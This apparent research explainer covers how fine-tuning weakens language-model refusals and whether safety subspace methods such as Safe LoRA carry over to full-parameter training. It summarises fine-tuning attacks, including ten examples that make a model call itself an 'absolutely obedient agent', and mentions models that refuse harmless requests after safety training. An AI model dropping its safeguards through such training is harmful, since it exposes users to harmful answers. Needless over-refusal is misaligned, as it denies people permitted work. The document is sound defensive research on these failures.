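# Safety subspace methods beyond LoRA: projection, merging and training constraints in full-parameter fine-tuning and continued pretraining

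## How fine-tuning weakens refusals, and what safety subspace methods do

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text. The resulting base model will continue almost any text, including a request for bomb-making instructions. Developers then align the model through instruction tuning, which trains it on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer. For harmful requests, the good answer is a refusal. A model that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests after this training is called an aligned model.

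Organisations often fine-tune aligned models, training them further on their own data, and this can weaken the models' refusals. Safety subspace methods aim to preserve or restore those refusals. They assume that refusal behaviour depends on a limited set of directions in the model's weights or internal activations, called the safety subspace, and they control what fine-tuning does along those directions. Researchers built and tested most of these methods on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that reduces computing requirements by restricting how the weights can change. It is much less clear how well they work when fine-tuning can change every weight without that restriction.

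### What happens to refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of how fine-tuning weakens refusals. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and fine-tuned all the weights of Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate every reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Training on ten harmful examples raised the share of replies rated 5 from 1.8% to 88.8% on GPT-3.5, at a cost of under $0.20, and from 0.3% to 50.0% on Llama 2, after five gradient steps. A separate set of ten examples contained nothing harmful but trained the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent. Training on these raised the share to as much as 87.3% on GPT-3.5 and 72.1% on Llama 2.

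Fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakened refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues took Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, removed its safety-related examples and trained on the remaining 50,000 for one pass. The share of fully harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% on GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% on Llama 2. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the Llama 2 figure reached 46.4%. More passes over the data did not increase the share further, and on GPT-3.5 it fell to 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues suspect that overfitting had by then also damaged the model's ability to answer harmful requests, so a lower share may reflect lost capability rather than greater safety.

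Newer models show the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five passes over 100 Alpaca examples. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

Fine-tuning does not always weaken refusals, and when it does, the size of the effect depends on the data. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that five passes over grade-school mathematics problems raised the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1.5% to 7.6%. Training the same model on database queries raised its ASR to 28.5%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small Llama model whose refusal rate instead rose from 82% to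 95% after benign LoRA training.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations: that alignment mostly shapes the first few tokens of an answer, that it sits in a sparse set of parameters, that the model reverts towards what it learned in its much longer pretraining, or that the new data resembles the alignment data closely enough to override it. Another possible cause is gradient conflict, in which a few training examples push the weights directly against safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. The attack success rate (ASR) still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples, so conflict makes the damage worse but cannot account for all of it.

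They also found the damage easy to reverse, with ten safety examples bringing ASR back to 0% after a 100-example run. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests and that fine-tuning disrupts the late layers that turn recognition into refusal. If they are right, a repair made after training could use that remaining recognition to restore refusals.

### What the scores measure

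ASR depends heavily on the judge. Qi and colleagues ran several judges over the same replies from GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for one epoch on Alpaca. A keyword list, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, flagged 44.6% of them. GPT-4 gave 31.8% the highest harmfulness score, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1.8%. The keyword list produced both false positives and false negatives. When asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, the model wrote one that found no link, but the list counted it as harmful. When the model gave instructions for attacking a website and added that such attacks are illegal, the list counted the warning as a refusal.

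The harmfulness score is the average of the 1-to-5 ratings, so it can hide a minority of very bad answers. Llama 2 averaged 1.79 after fine-tuning on Alpaca, where 1 is the best possible score, but about one reply in six scored 5. Guo and colleagues use GPT-4o mini as their judge, while Zhang and colleagues use a purpose-built classifier, so comparing ASR levels between papers is usually uninformative. A change in ASR within one paper is still informative.

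### The update as a matrix

Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Subtract the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it, and the difference is the update, ΔW. Real matrices have thousands of rows and columns, but two of each are enough to show the operations:

```
ΔW = [ 6  -4 ]
     [ 8   3 ]
```

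An input of (1, 0) now produces an output that differs from the old one by (6, 8), a change of length 10. An input of (0, 1) produces a change of (−4, 3), of length 5. These two changes are perpendicular, and so are the two inputs. Singular value decomposition finds such pairs for any matrix. It writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each consisting of one input direction, one output direction and a strength, the singular value:

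```
ΔW = 10 · (0.6, 0.8)ᵀ(1, 0)  +  5 · (-0.8, 0.6)ᵀ(0, 1)
```

The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, here 2, the maximum for a two-by-two matrix. The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the update and is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here it is √(36 + 16 + 64 + 9) = √125, or about 11.2. The squared singular values have the same sum, 100 + 25, so the larger piece accounts for 80% of the squared size.

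Projection splits a matrix into the part that lies in a chosen subspace and the part that does not. Suppose the subspace consists of the first output coordinate. The projector P is then the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the projector onto the complement is I − P, where I is the identity matrix:

```
PΔW = [ 6  -4 ]        (I - P)ΔW = [ 0   0 ]
      [ 0   0 ]                    [ 8   3 ]
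```

The two parts add up to ΔW, and their squared norms, 52 and 73, add up to 125. For a subspace with several dimensions, let U be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning it; then P = UUᵀ. A projector on the left, as above, restricts the output directions, while one on the right restricts the input directions. For example, ΔW(I − P) has columns (0, 0) and (−4, 3), so it leaves the model's response to the input (1, 0) unchanged.

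A method may keep the part of the update inside the subspace if the subspace contains the directions that alignment training moved along, but it should keep the part outside if the subspace contains directions that fine-tuning must leave alone. The literature calls both operations safety projection. The size of the subspace also matters, because a projector onto the whole space is the identity matrix I and leaves the update unchanged.

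### LoRA, full-parameter fine-tuning and continued pretraining

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA serves as the update. The update's rank cannot exceed r, the number of columns in B. With r = 1, the column (6, 8) and the row (1, 0) would reproduce the larger piece of the example, but no single column and row could reproduce both pieces. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, and LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers for it, one for every 256 entries. Many users also attach LoRA to only some matrices. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied it at rank 8 to two kinds of attention matrix, leaving every other weight in the model unchanged.

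Full-parameter fine-tuning has neither limit, so it can change every matrix, and the update to each can have any rank. Continued pretraining usually updates all the weights too, but for longer and on different data. The model goes back to predicting the next token over a large corpus, typically to learn a language or a technical domain, and that corpus may contain no instructions or refusals.

Direct comparisons conflict on whether low rank by itself protects refusals. On Alpaca, Qi and colleagues found LoRA somewhat less safe than full-parameter training, with 25.2% of replies fully harmful compared with 16.1%. Guo and colleagues found LoRA much safer. After training on 100 examples, Llama 3.1 had an attack success rate of 2.4% with rank-32 LoRA and 75.4% with full-parameter training. After 5,000 examples, the rates were 44.8% and 71.2%.

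Neither comparison isolates rank, because both papers used different learning rates and batch sizes for the two kinds of training. Some difference is normal because LoRA tolerates higher learning rates; *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) uses a rate ten times higher for LoRA. But in Guo and colleagues' experiment, full training also badly damaged the model's general ability. After 5,000 examples, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while LoRA kept it at 65.3%. The gap in ASR may be due as much to how far training moved the model from its starting point as to the rank of the update.

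### Three classes of method

The simplest remedy is to mix some refusals into the training data, but this helps only partly. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to Alpaca, the share of fully harmful GPT-3.5 replies fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that the protection also weakens with more training. In their database-query runs on Llama 3.1, the attack success rate for a method that mixes in safety data was 20.0% after five passes and 38.5% after twenty.

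Subspace methods work on the weights or the gradients. Reviews of the wider field, such as *SafeTuneBed* (2025), group defences by whether they act during alignment, during fine-tuning or afterwards. For a user who already has an aligned model, the relevant methods are those that act during or after fine-tuning. Those that act afterwards can be grouped further by what they do to the weights.

| Class | What it does | What it needs |
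|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc projection | Projects the finished update onto a chosen subspace or its complement | Weights before and after fine-tuning, and a source for the subspace, often the base weights; no access to training |
| Merging or selective reversal | Combines the fine-tuned model with a safer one, adds a safety vector, or resets selected weights | Fine-tuned weights and a safer reference model; often safety data to choose weights or mixing proportions |
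| In-training constraint | Restricts each training step or the form the update can take | Control of the training run; usually safety examples or activations recorded from them |

Safe LoRA is the standard example of post-hoc projection. It takes its subspace from the difference between the aligned and base weights, so it needs neither safety data nor retraining. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a merging method that fuses the initially aligned model with the fine-tuned one to recover the aligned model's safeguards. Zhang and colleagues' method constrains training by removing the part of each gradient that conflicts with a safety direction, which they can estimate from a single safety example.

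The choice between post-hoc and training-time methods depends partly on access to the weights and the training run. Someone who downloads a finished model can apply only post-hoc methods, and cannot project against the base weights if the developer never released them. A company that sells fine-tuning controls the training run, so it can use either kind. *Antibody* (2026) notes that repair after training gives such a provider more control, because some other defences succeed only under particular training settings.

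### Three tests of transfer

A method designed on LoRA transfers to full-parameter training if it passes three tests.

A method is computable in this setting only if each step has a defined result and is feasible to run when the update has full rank and changes every matrix. A procedure that manipulates the LoRA factors B and A directly cannot be applied, because a full update has no such factors. Memory is less of an obstacle. Three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 48 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but a post-hoc method can load them one layer at a time, as Hsu and colleagues do with their alignment matrices.

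The repaired model should refuse about as often as the aligned model did before fine-tuning, measured on the same requests with the same judge. If fine-tuning raises the attack success rate from 6% to 75% and the repair lowers it to 40%, the repaired model still answers more than six times as many harmful requests as the aligned model did.

The *task gain*, meaning the improvement that the fine-tuning was meant to produce, should survive. Without this test, a method could pass the other two by setting ΔW to zero, which is easy to compute for an update of any rank and exactly restores the aligned model, including its refusals. A projection that discards most of a large update may likewise bring refusals back only because little fine-tuning remains. The natural control is to shrink the whole update by the same amount and check whether the projection does any better.

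The useful measure is the share of the fine-tuning gain that remains after repair, (repaired − aligned) / (fine-tuned − aligned), where each term is a score on the intended task. If an aligned model solves 40% of a set of problems, the fine-tuned model 60% and the repaired model 50%, half the gain is gone, which the 50% score alone doesn't show. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes its accuracy on mathematics problems after benign tuning as "competitive", which could mean that it kept most of the gain or very little, depending on the aligned model's score. Experiments on purely harmful data cannot measure this share because they produce no gain worth keeping.

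A method may not be able to pass all three tests on a given task. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how far safety and capability can rise together, with data similarity among the factors studied. In practice, when Zhang and colleagues varied the relative weight of safety and task data during training, they found that a fairly wide range of settings worked for code generation but only a narrow range worked for mathematics.

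## How full-parameter updates differ from LoRA updates

Full-parameter updates usually spread over far more directions than a LoRA adapter can, but they are not always larger. In a direct comparison on safety training, they were smaller than the LoRA updates in most layers. Adapting a safety method designed for LoRA to full updates may therefore take more than increasing its strength or enlarging its subspace.

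Testing the expectation requires distinguishing four properties of the update: its overall norm, how much it changes each weight, how many directions it effectively uses, and which parts of the model it changes.

### Norm, change per weight and rank in one matrix

Rank-8 LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers (2 × 4,096 × 8) for a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, which has 16.8 million entries. But the update BA is a matrix of the same size, and its entries are normally all nonzero. LoRA therefore limits the rank of the update to at most 8, but doesn't limit how many weights change or by how much.

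Suppose a LoRA update and a full update both have a Frobenius norm of 1. The root-mean-square change per weight is 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, in both. If the full update leaves 80% of the weights unchanged, the root-mean-square change in the remaining 20% must be about 2.2 times as large to give the same norm.

Rank determines how many directions share an update's norm. If the norm is 1 and the singular values are equal, each is 1/√8, or 0.35, in a rank-8 LoRA update and 1/64, or 0.016, in a full update of rank 4,096. For an input of length 1 along one of its eight directions, the LoRA update changes the output by 0.35, while the full update changes it by at most 0.016 for any input of that length. For a random input, the typical change is 0.016 in both cases. Two updates with the same norm and the same average effect can therefore differ more than twentyfold in their effect on particular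 inputs.

### Full updates are not always larger

LoRA updates are not guaranteed to be smaller than full-parameter updates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sets out the usual argument that they must be. The best rank-k approximation of a full update keeps only its k largest singular values, so its norm is lower. In the two-by-two example of the previous section, the full update has norm 11.2 and its best rank-1 approximation has norm 10. If LoRA came close to this approximation, its update would be smaller than the full one and would grow with k. However, LoRA training has its own starting point and learning rate, and nothing forces BA to approximate the truncated full update.

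Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, measured LoRA and full-parameter updates from extra safety training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training used about 4,000 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get round a model's refusals. Refusal training paired the prompts with safe answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught the model to prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one. LoRA runs used only safety data, and full-parameter runs used either the same data or a mixture with 12,000 general examples.

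The researchers then computed the Frobenius norm of ΔW for every attention and MLP matrix. LoRA produced larger updates than full-parameter training in most layers, which contradicts the premise that full-parameter updates are larger. Full-parameter updates grew considerably when the general examples were added, and DPO produced much smaller updates than refusal training.

The learning rate, which was ten times higher for LoRA, is probably part of the explanation. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each trained parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step, as the AI company Thinking Machines notes in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). The same reasoning would explain the growth with data, since the mixture has four times as many examples and so needs about four times as many steps at a fixed batch size.

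The tenfold gap in this experiment, however, is consistent with other work. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best learning rate was consistently about ten times the best rate for full training, and *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) had recommended a similar ratio, so people who tune each method properly will often give LoRA the higher rate. Mou and colleagues measured training that strengthens refusals, so it remains an open question which update is larger when ordinary data weaken them.

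The table gives their ASR on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, and their accuracy on MMLU, both as percentages. The classifier Llama Guard 2 judged the responses to the jailbreak prompts.

| Training | Qwen ASR | Qwen MMLU | Llama ASR | Llama MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.05 | 70.43 | 18.30 | 54.48 |
| Refusal, full, safety data only | 0.05 | 67.22 | 0.05 | 9.34 |
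| Refusal, full, mixed data | 16.25 | 68.84 | 15.30 | 63.41 |
| Refusal, LoRA, safety data only | 7.80 | 69.47 | 0.45 | 53.49 |
| DPO, full, safety data only | 15.95 | 69.98 | 6.45 | 11.83 |
| DPO, full, mixed data | 29.95 | 70.50 | 21.15 | 54.98 |
| DPO, LoRA, safety data only | 29.40 | 70.20 | 11.15 | 54.40 |

On the same safety data, full-parameter training always reduced attack success rate (ASR) more than LoRA did, but LoRA did less damage to other capabilities. Full-parameter refusal training cut Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 71.2% to 60.4%, while LoRA lowered it only to 70.2%.

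The lowest MMLU figures overstate the damage. Lost knowledge alone cannot explain a score of 9.34%, which is far below chance. Mou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it began with the right option, and they found that models trained this way often refused harmless requests. After full DPO on safety data, Llama scored 11.83% on MMLU but still solved 45.8% of the MATH-500 problems, the same share as before. Much of the MMLU drop therefore probably comes from refusals or a changed answer format. Llama's starting MMLU score of 54.48% is also well below the 68.6% that Guo and colleagues reported for the same model, which suggests that the scoring rule lowered that score too.

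### LoRA adds new directions, full training adjusts old ones

According to Mou and colleagues, the larger update does less harm to general ability because of its direction. For each weight matrix, they computed the dot product of every pair formed from the eight strongest input directions of ΔW and the eight strongest of the original weights. A value of 0 means that two directions are perpendicular, and 1 means that they coincide. They kept the highest value for each matrix. In the five matrices with the most overlap, these values were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training.

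Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a dot product of about 0.016, and the largest among 64 such pairs would be around 0.04. The LoRA update was therefore almost as unrelated to the model's main directions as a random update would be. Consistent with this, LoRA refusal training shifted the model's activations less than full-parameter refusal training did on harmless prompts, and more on jailbreak prompts.

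The orthogonality claim covers only the eight strongest directions of matrices that have thousands, and an update cannot be perpendicular to all of them. The overlap also varies with the training data. LoRA adapters that Mou and colleagues trained on 4,000 finance or code examples overlapped more with the strongest directions than the safety adapter did, and reduced general performance more.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues had found a related difference a year earlier in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024). They compared the singular vectors of the original and fine-tuned weights in RoBERTa, a smaller language model, and in Llama-2-7B models trained on code or mathematics. LoRA added what they called intruder dimensions, which are strong new singular vectors that resemble none of the original ones. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to existing directions, and the ten strongest singular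 vectors of the resulting models almost never included an intruder dimension. The Llama models had intruder dimensions at LoRA ranks up to 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none and looked much like full fine-tuning.

Both papers find that LoRA moves weights in unfamiliar directions, but they disagree about the effect. Mou and colleagues see the separation as protective, while Shuttleworth and colleagues found that intruder dimensions cause forgetting, meaning a loss of what the model learned in pretraining. To test this, they scaled the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix down to 30% of its strength in a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics. This removed 33.3% of the forgetting and lowered task accuracy by 0.1%. Scaling down ordinary singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse.

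The learning rate may reconcile the two findings. LoRA usually forgot less than full training in Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments, but high learning rates produced many intruder dimensions and made LoRA forget more. LoRA also lost earlier skills faster than full training, at every rank, when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence and merged each adapter into the weights before training the next. Mou and colleagues saw no such decline over three rounds of LoRA safety training on Llama, where ASR fell from 18.30% to 1.50% and MMLU stayed within a point of its starting value. However, three rounds of similar data are a milder test than six different tasks. Neither paper tracked refusals while a model learned something unrelated to safety.

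### Full updates have a few strong directions and a long tail

Biderman and colleagues (2024) found evidence that full-parameter updates have high rank. They continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code, updating all the weights, and counted how many singular directions accounted for 90% of each update's squared size. At the earliest checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, this number was already 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter, and it rose as training continued. It was higher for MLP matrices than for attention matrices, and seemed lower in the first and last layers than in the middle ones.

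Biderman and colleagues warned that they had analysed only continued pretraining, and that instruction fine-tuning might give lower ranks. They also saw nothing unusual in the singular values, since adding a little random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar spectrum. Altaf (2026) revisits both points in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* by fine-tuning every weight of two small models and comparing the updates with random matrices of the same shape.

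The comparison uses several definitions of effective rank, which can disagree. One counts the directions needed to reach 90% of the squared size. For the earlier two-by-two update, with singular values 10 and 5, that count is 2, because the larger direction holds only 80%. Stable rank divides the total squared size by the largest squared singular value, which gives 125/100 = 1.25, close to a single direction.

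The table shows Altaf's averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first three numeric columns are shares of the maximum possible rank, and the last is the share of squared size in the strongest direction.

| Matrix | Directions at least 1% as strong as the top one | Directions holding 90% of squared size | Stable rank | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update from 10,000 instruction examples | 97.3% | 54.1% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
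| Update from text in scrambled word order | 94.1% | 44.0% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Random noise | 99.6% | 71.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |
| Original weights | 97.6% | 59.0% | 17.8% | 2.2% |

By a simple count of directions, the instruction update looks almost like noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower. Both measures are accurate because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones that holds most of its squared size. By contrast, a rank-8 LoRA update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix can use at most 0.2% of the possible directions on any of these measures. On Altaf's figures, a rank-8 copy of a full update could capture at most 33.6% of its squared size, because the strongest direction holds 4.2% and none of the other seven can hold more.

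These results show that high-rank updates also occur outside continued pretraining, and Altaf found the same pattern in thirteen pairs of released models of up to 8 billion parameters. They don't show that an update's shape carries any safety information. DPO produced the same shape whether its preference labels were real or half of them were swapped at random, and training on scrambled text produced the most concentrated update. Other evidence is needed to determine whether safety occupies its own directions.

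Full-parameter updates aren't always this spread out. In *Behemoth* (2026), which uses a small model trained on synthetic data, fewer than 40 of 256 directions captured 95% of the change from a single factual edit. But the measured rank poorly predicted how large a LoRA adapter the same edit needed. The number of trained parameters doesn't determine the effective rank either. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) compared ways of training Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems. DoRA and QuanTA, adapters that are structured differently from LoRA and train under 0.6% of the parameters, produced updates of higher effective rank than full training.

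### When LoRA learns as much as full training

LoRA and full-parameter training can perform equally well on the intended task even when they produce different weights. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with both methods, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and tuning the learning rate for each setup. On one instruction dataset and one reasoning dataset, high-rank LoRA and full-parameter training had nearly the same loss curves. Lower-rank LoRA matched them at first but then fell behind, and it did so earlier at lower ranks. Thinking Machines interpret this as the adapter running out of capacity to store information from the data.

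LoRA adapters on the MLP matrices alone did better than adapters on the attention matrices alone, even with similar numbers of trained parameters (0.24 and 0.25 billion). Using both was no better than using the MLP adapters alone. In some settings, large batches hurt LoRA more than full-parameter training, and a higher rank did not help.

Biderman and colleagues' earlier results are consistent with a limit on LoRA's capacity. After 20 billion tokens of code, full training solved 26.3% of HumanEval's programming problems and rank-256 LoRA solved 22.4%. After training on a much smaller set of programming instructions, the best scores were 49.7% for full training and 49.8% for LoRA. LoRA is therefore a reasonable substitute for full training on most instruction data, but less so for continued pretraining.

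The experiments showed this equivalence only for loss and performance on the intended task. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that models with equal task accuracy could forget very different amounts. A method that restores refusals after LoRA training could therefore fail on a fully fine-tuned model that performs the task equally well.

### Reinforcement learning makes smaller changes, partly hidden by rounding

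Full-parameter reinforcement learning leaves far more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they included DPO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers and matrices. In two test cases, retraining only those weights, with the rest frozen, gave nearly the same model as training everything.

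Rounding accounts for much of the apparent inactivity. Released models usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a total change below roughly 0.00006 can disappear when the model is saved. If every weight in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix moved by that amount, the update would have a norm of 0.25, but the saved weights could be unchanged.

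Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*The Path Not Taken*, 2025) repeated the count with a test suited to this format and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, depending on the model. Most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate enough for the small changes to register. Altaf had the same problem in supervised training. In his first runs, which kept the weights in bfloat16 throughout, 77% to 98% never changed.

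Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding reveals a real bias in where reinforcement learning makes its larger changes. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. Reinforcement learning updates were mostly outside the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest singular directions, whereas supervised fine-tuning concentrated on those weights and rotated the directions more. Full-parameter updates therefore differ between the two forms of training, and a safety method tested on one may have to handle quite different changes in the other.

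Mukherjee and colleagues also reported that the sparse updates had more than 99% of the maximum rank. That figure is less certain, because rounding errors raise the measured rank by adding many weak directions. Altaf found that rounding could account for much of the rank in a similar measurement of the DPO and reinforcement learning stages of OLMo 2, an openly released model. Small updates may also need little capacity. Thinking Machines matched full-parameter reinforcement learning on mathematics with rank-1 LoRA, and attributes this to the small amount of information in the rewards. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provides about 320,000 bits if each attempt yields one bit, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters.

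### Embeddings, normalisation and the output layer

LoRA applied to "all" matrices usually covers only the four attention and three MLP matrices in each layer. Full training can also change the embeddings, which turn each token into a vector; the output layer, which turns the final vector into scores for the next token; and the normalisation weights, which rescale activations between the other operations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the embeddings and output layer each hold 128,256 × 4,096 parameters, for a total of about 1.05 billion, or 13% of the model.

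Much less is known about how these parts change. Mou and colleagues compared attention and MLP matrices, and Altaf excluded embeddings and the output layer. Mukherjee and colleagues examined normalisation weights and found that reinforcement learning hardly changed them. Rounding may also contribute to this, because the gaps between bfloat16 values widen as the values grow. A normalisation weight just above 0.5 must move by about 0.002 before its stored value changes, which is about thirty times the threshold for a weight of 0.02.

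Normalisation weights form a vector rather than a matrix, so they have no singular directions to compare. A method defined only for attention and MLP matrices must either copy all other weights from the aligned model, which could remove some of the task gain, or keep their updated values, which could preserve some of the damage to refusals.

### The differences that matter to a safety method

An update's rank affects what projection can do to it. Suppose a safety subspace covers 100 of 4,096 directions. A rank-8 update can lie almost entirely inside or outside that subspace, but the long tail of a full-parameter update will lie partly in both. If the tail is spread evenly, about 2.4% of its squared size falls inside. Keeping only that part would discard nearly all of the tail, along with any task gain it carries, while removing that part would barely change the update's size. Removing it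 could still work if the damage to refusals were concentrated there.

Hsu and colleagues tested Safe LoRA with adapters on two kinds of attention matrix, so their projection could correct every weight that training had changed. With full-parameter training, projecting only those matrices would leave changes to the MLP matrices, embeddings and output layer uncorrected, and the experiments on LoRA placement suggest that much of the learning happens in the MLP matrices.

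A subspace size or projection threshold that suits 100 training examples may be wrong for 100,000, even for the same model and task. More training can increase the norm of both LoRA and full-parameter updates. LoRA's rank cannot exceed its fixed limit, but Biderman and colleagues found that the effective rank of full-parameter updates kept rising with more training.

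## Projecting a finished update with Safe LoRA when the change is full-rank

Safe LoRA does not require a low-rank update, so anyone who has the base, aligned and fine-tuned weights can run it on a fully fine-tuned model. However, its exact projection leaves the update to a square weight matrix unchanged if the alignment matrix has full rank, and the faster version that Hsu and colleagues used for their main results probably removes nearly all of the fine-tuning. Their one test on a fully fine-tuned model cannot rule this out, because the training data were purely harmful and produced no task gain.

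### How Safe LoRA works

For each weight matrix, Hsu and colleagues compute an alignment matrix, V, by subtracting the weights of an unaligned model from those of the aligned model. By default, the unaligned model is the base model, since developers of open models often release both the base and aligned versions. When they instead used an aligned model that had lost its refusals through harmful fine-tuning, the repaired models behaved almost identically.

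They then build a projector from V:

```
Ĉ = V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ
```

Multiplying an update by Ĉ keeps the part whose outputs lie in the column space of V and discards the rest. V is meant to mark the directions in which alignment training moved the model, so an update confined to those directions should do little to weaken refusals.

Because the inverse is slow to compute, Hsu and colleagues also propose a substitute, which divides by the Frobenius norm of V instead:

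```
C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖
```

On an Nvidia H100 GPU, generating C took 0.0086 seconds and generating Ĉ took 2.17 seconds. If those times are for one matrix, the time saved by using C matters little in practice. Generating Ĉ for all 224 attention and MLP matrices of Llama-2-7B would take roughly eight minutes, or somewhat longer because the MLP matrices are larger.

Projecting every matrix could remove too much of what the model has learned, so Safe LoRA first computes a similarity score between each update and its projected version:

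```
score = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖)
```

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products, so the score is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. If the score falls below a threshold τ, CΔW replaces ΔW; otherwise ΔW is unchanged. A user can instead project the K matrices with the lowest scores, for a chosen K. *SafeCOMM* (2025), a study of language models for telecommunications, uses the same threshold rule and extends the approach to continued pretraining.

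With LoRA, the projected update C(BA) equals (CB)A. Safe LoRA can therefore replace the factor B with CB, and the result is still an adapter of the same rank. For a full update, Hsu and colleagues multiply the whole difference between the weights:

```
W_repaired = W_start + C (W_fine-tuned − W_start)
```

The paper calls the starting weights "pre-trained", but these must be the weights of the aligned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. If they were the base weights, using C to shrink the difference would push the model back towards the base model, which answers harmful requests. The repaired model in the experiment refused them.

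### The exact projector can be the identity

If V is square and invertible, the exact projector simplifies:

```
Ĉ = V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I
```

An invertible matrix can produce every possible output vector, so no part of the update lies outside its reach. Take an alignment matrix that changes three directions by very different amounts:

```
V = diag(3, 1, 0.1)

VᵀV         = diag(9, 1, 0.01)
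(VᵀV)⁻¹     = diag(1/9, 1, 100)
V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ  = diag(1, 1, 1)
```

The projector gives the weakest direction the same weight as the strongest. Making V ten times smaller, diag(0.3, 0.1, 0.01), gives the same result. The projector would remove only a direction that alignment left completely unchanged. The update and its projection are the same matrix, so their similarity score is exactly 1 and no threshold below 1 would select anything.

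Real alignment matrices are probably close to this case. Developers usually align models by training all the weights, and Altaf found that the differences between released models of up to 8 billion parameters spread over most of the available directions. The table shows what the exact projector would do to a fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B if V has the highest rank its shape allows. Rows correspond to outputs and columns to inputs.

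| Matrices | Shape | Output directions that the projector keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4,096 × 4,096 | All 4,096 |
| MLP gate and up | 11,008 × 4,096 | 4,096 of 11,008 |
| MLP down | 4,096 × 11,008 | All 4,096 |
| Output layer | 32,000 × 4,096 | 4,096 of 32,000 |

For the MLP down matrices, VᵀV has no inverse because V has more columns than rows. The usual replacement is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero singular values and leaves the zeros alone, but this again makes the projector the identity. The gate, up and output matrices have more rows than columns, so the columns of V cannot span the output space and the projection removes part of the update. In the gate and up matrices, an update spread evenly over all output directions would keep about 37% of its squared size. But the method would then repair parts of the model according to matrix shape, which is unrelated to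 safety.

Hsu and colleagues' rationale for Safe LoRA also relies on low rank. They argue that LoRA searches for solutions among low-rank matrices, and that projecting the result finds one that also lies in the space of safe changes. Full-parameter training doesn't restrict the update to low-rank matrices, and if V is invertible, the projection doesn't restrict it either.

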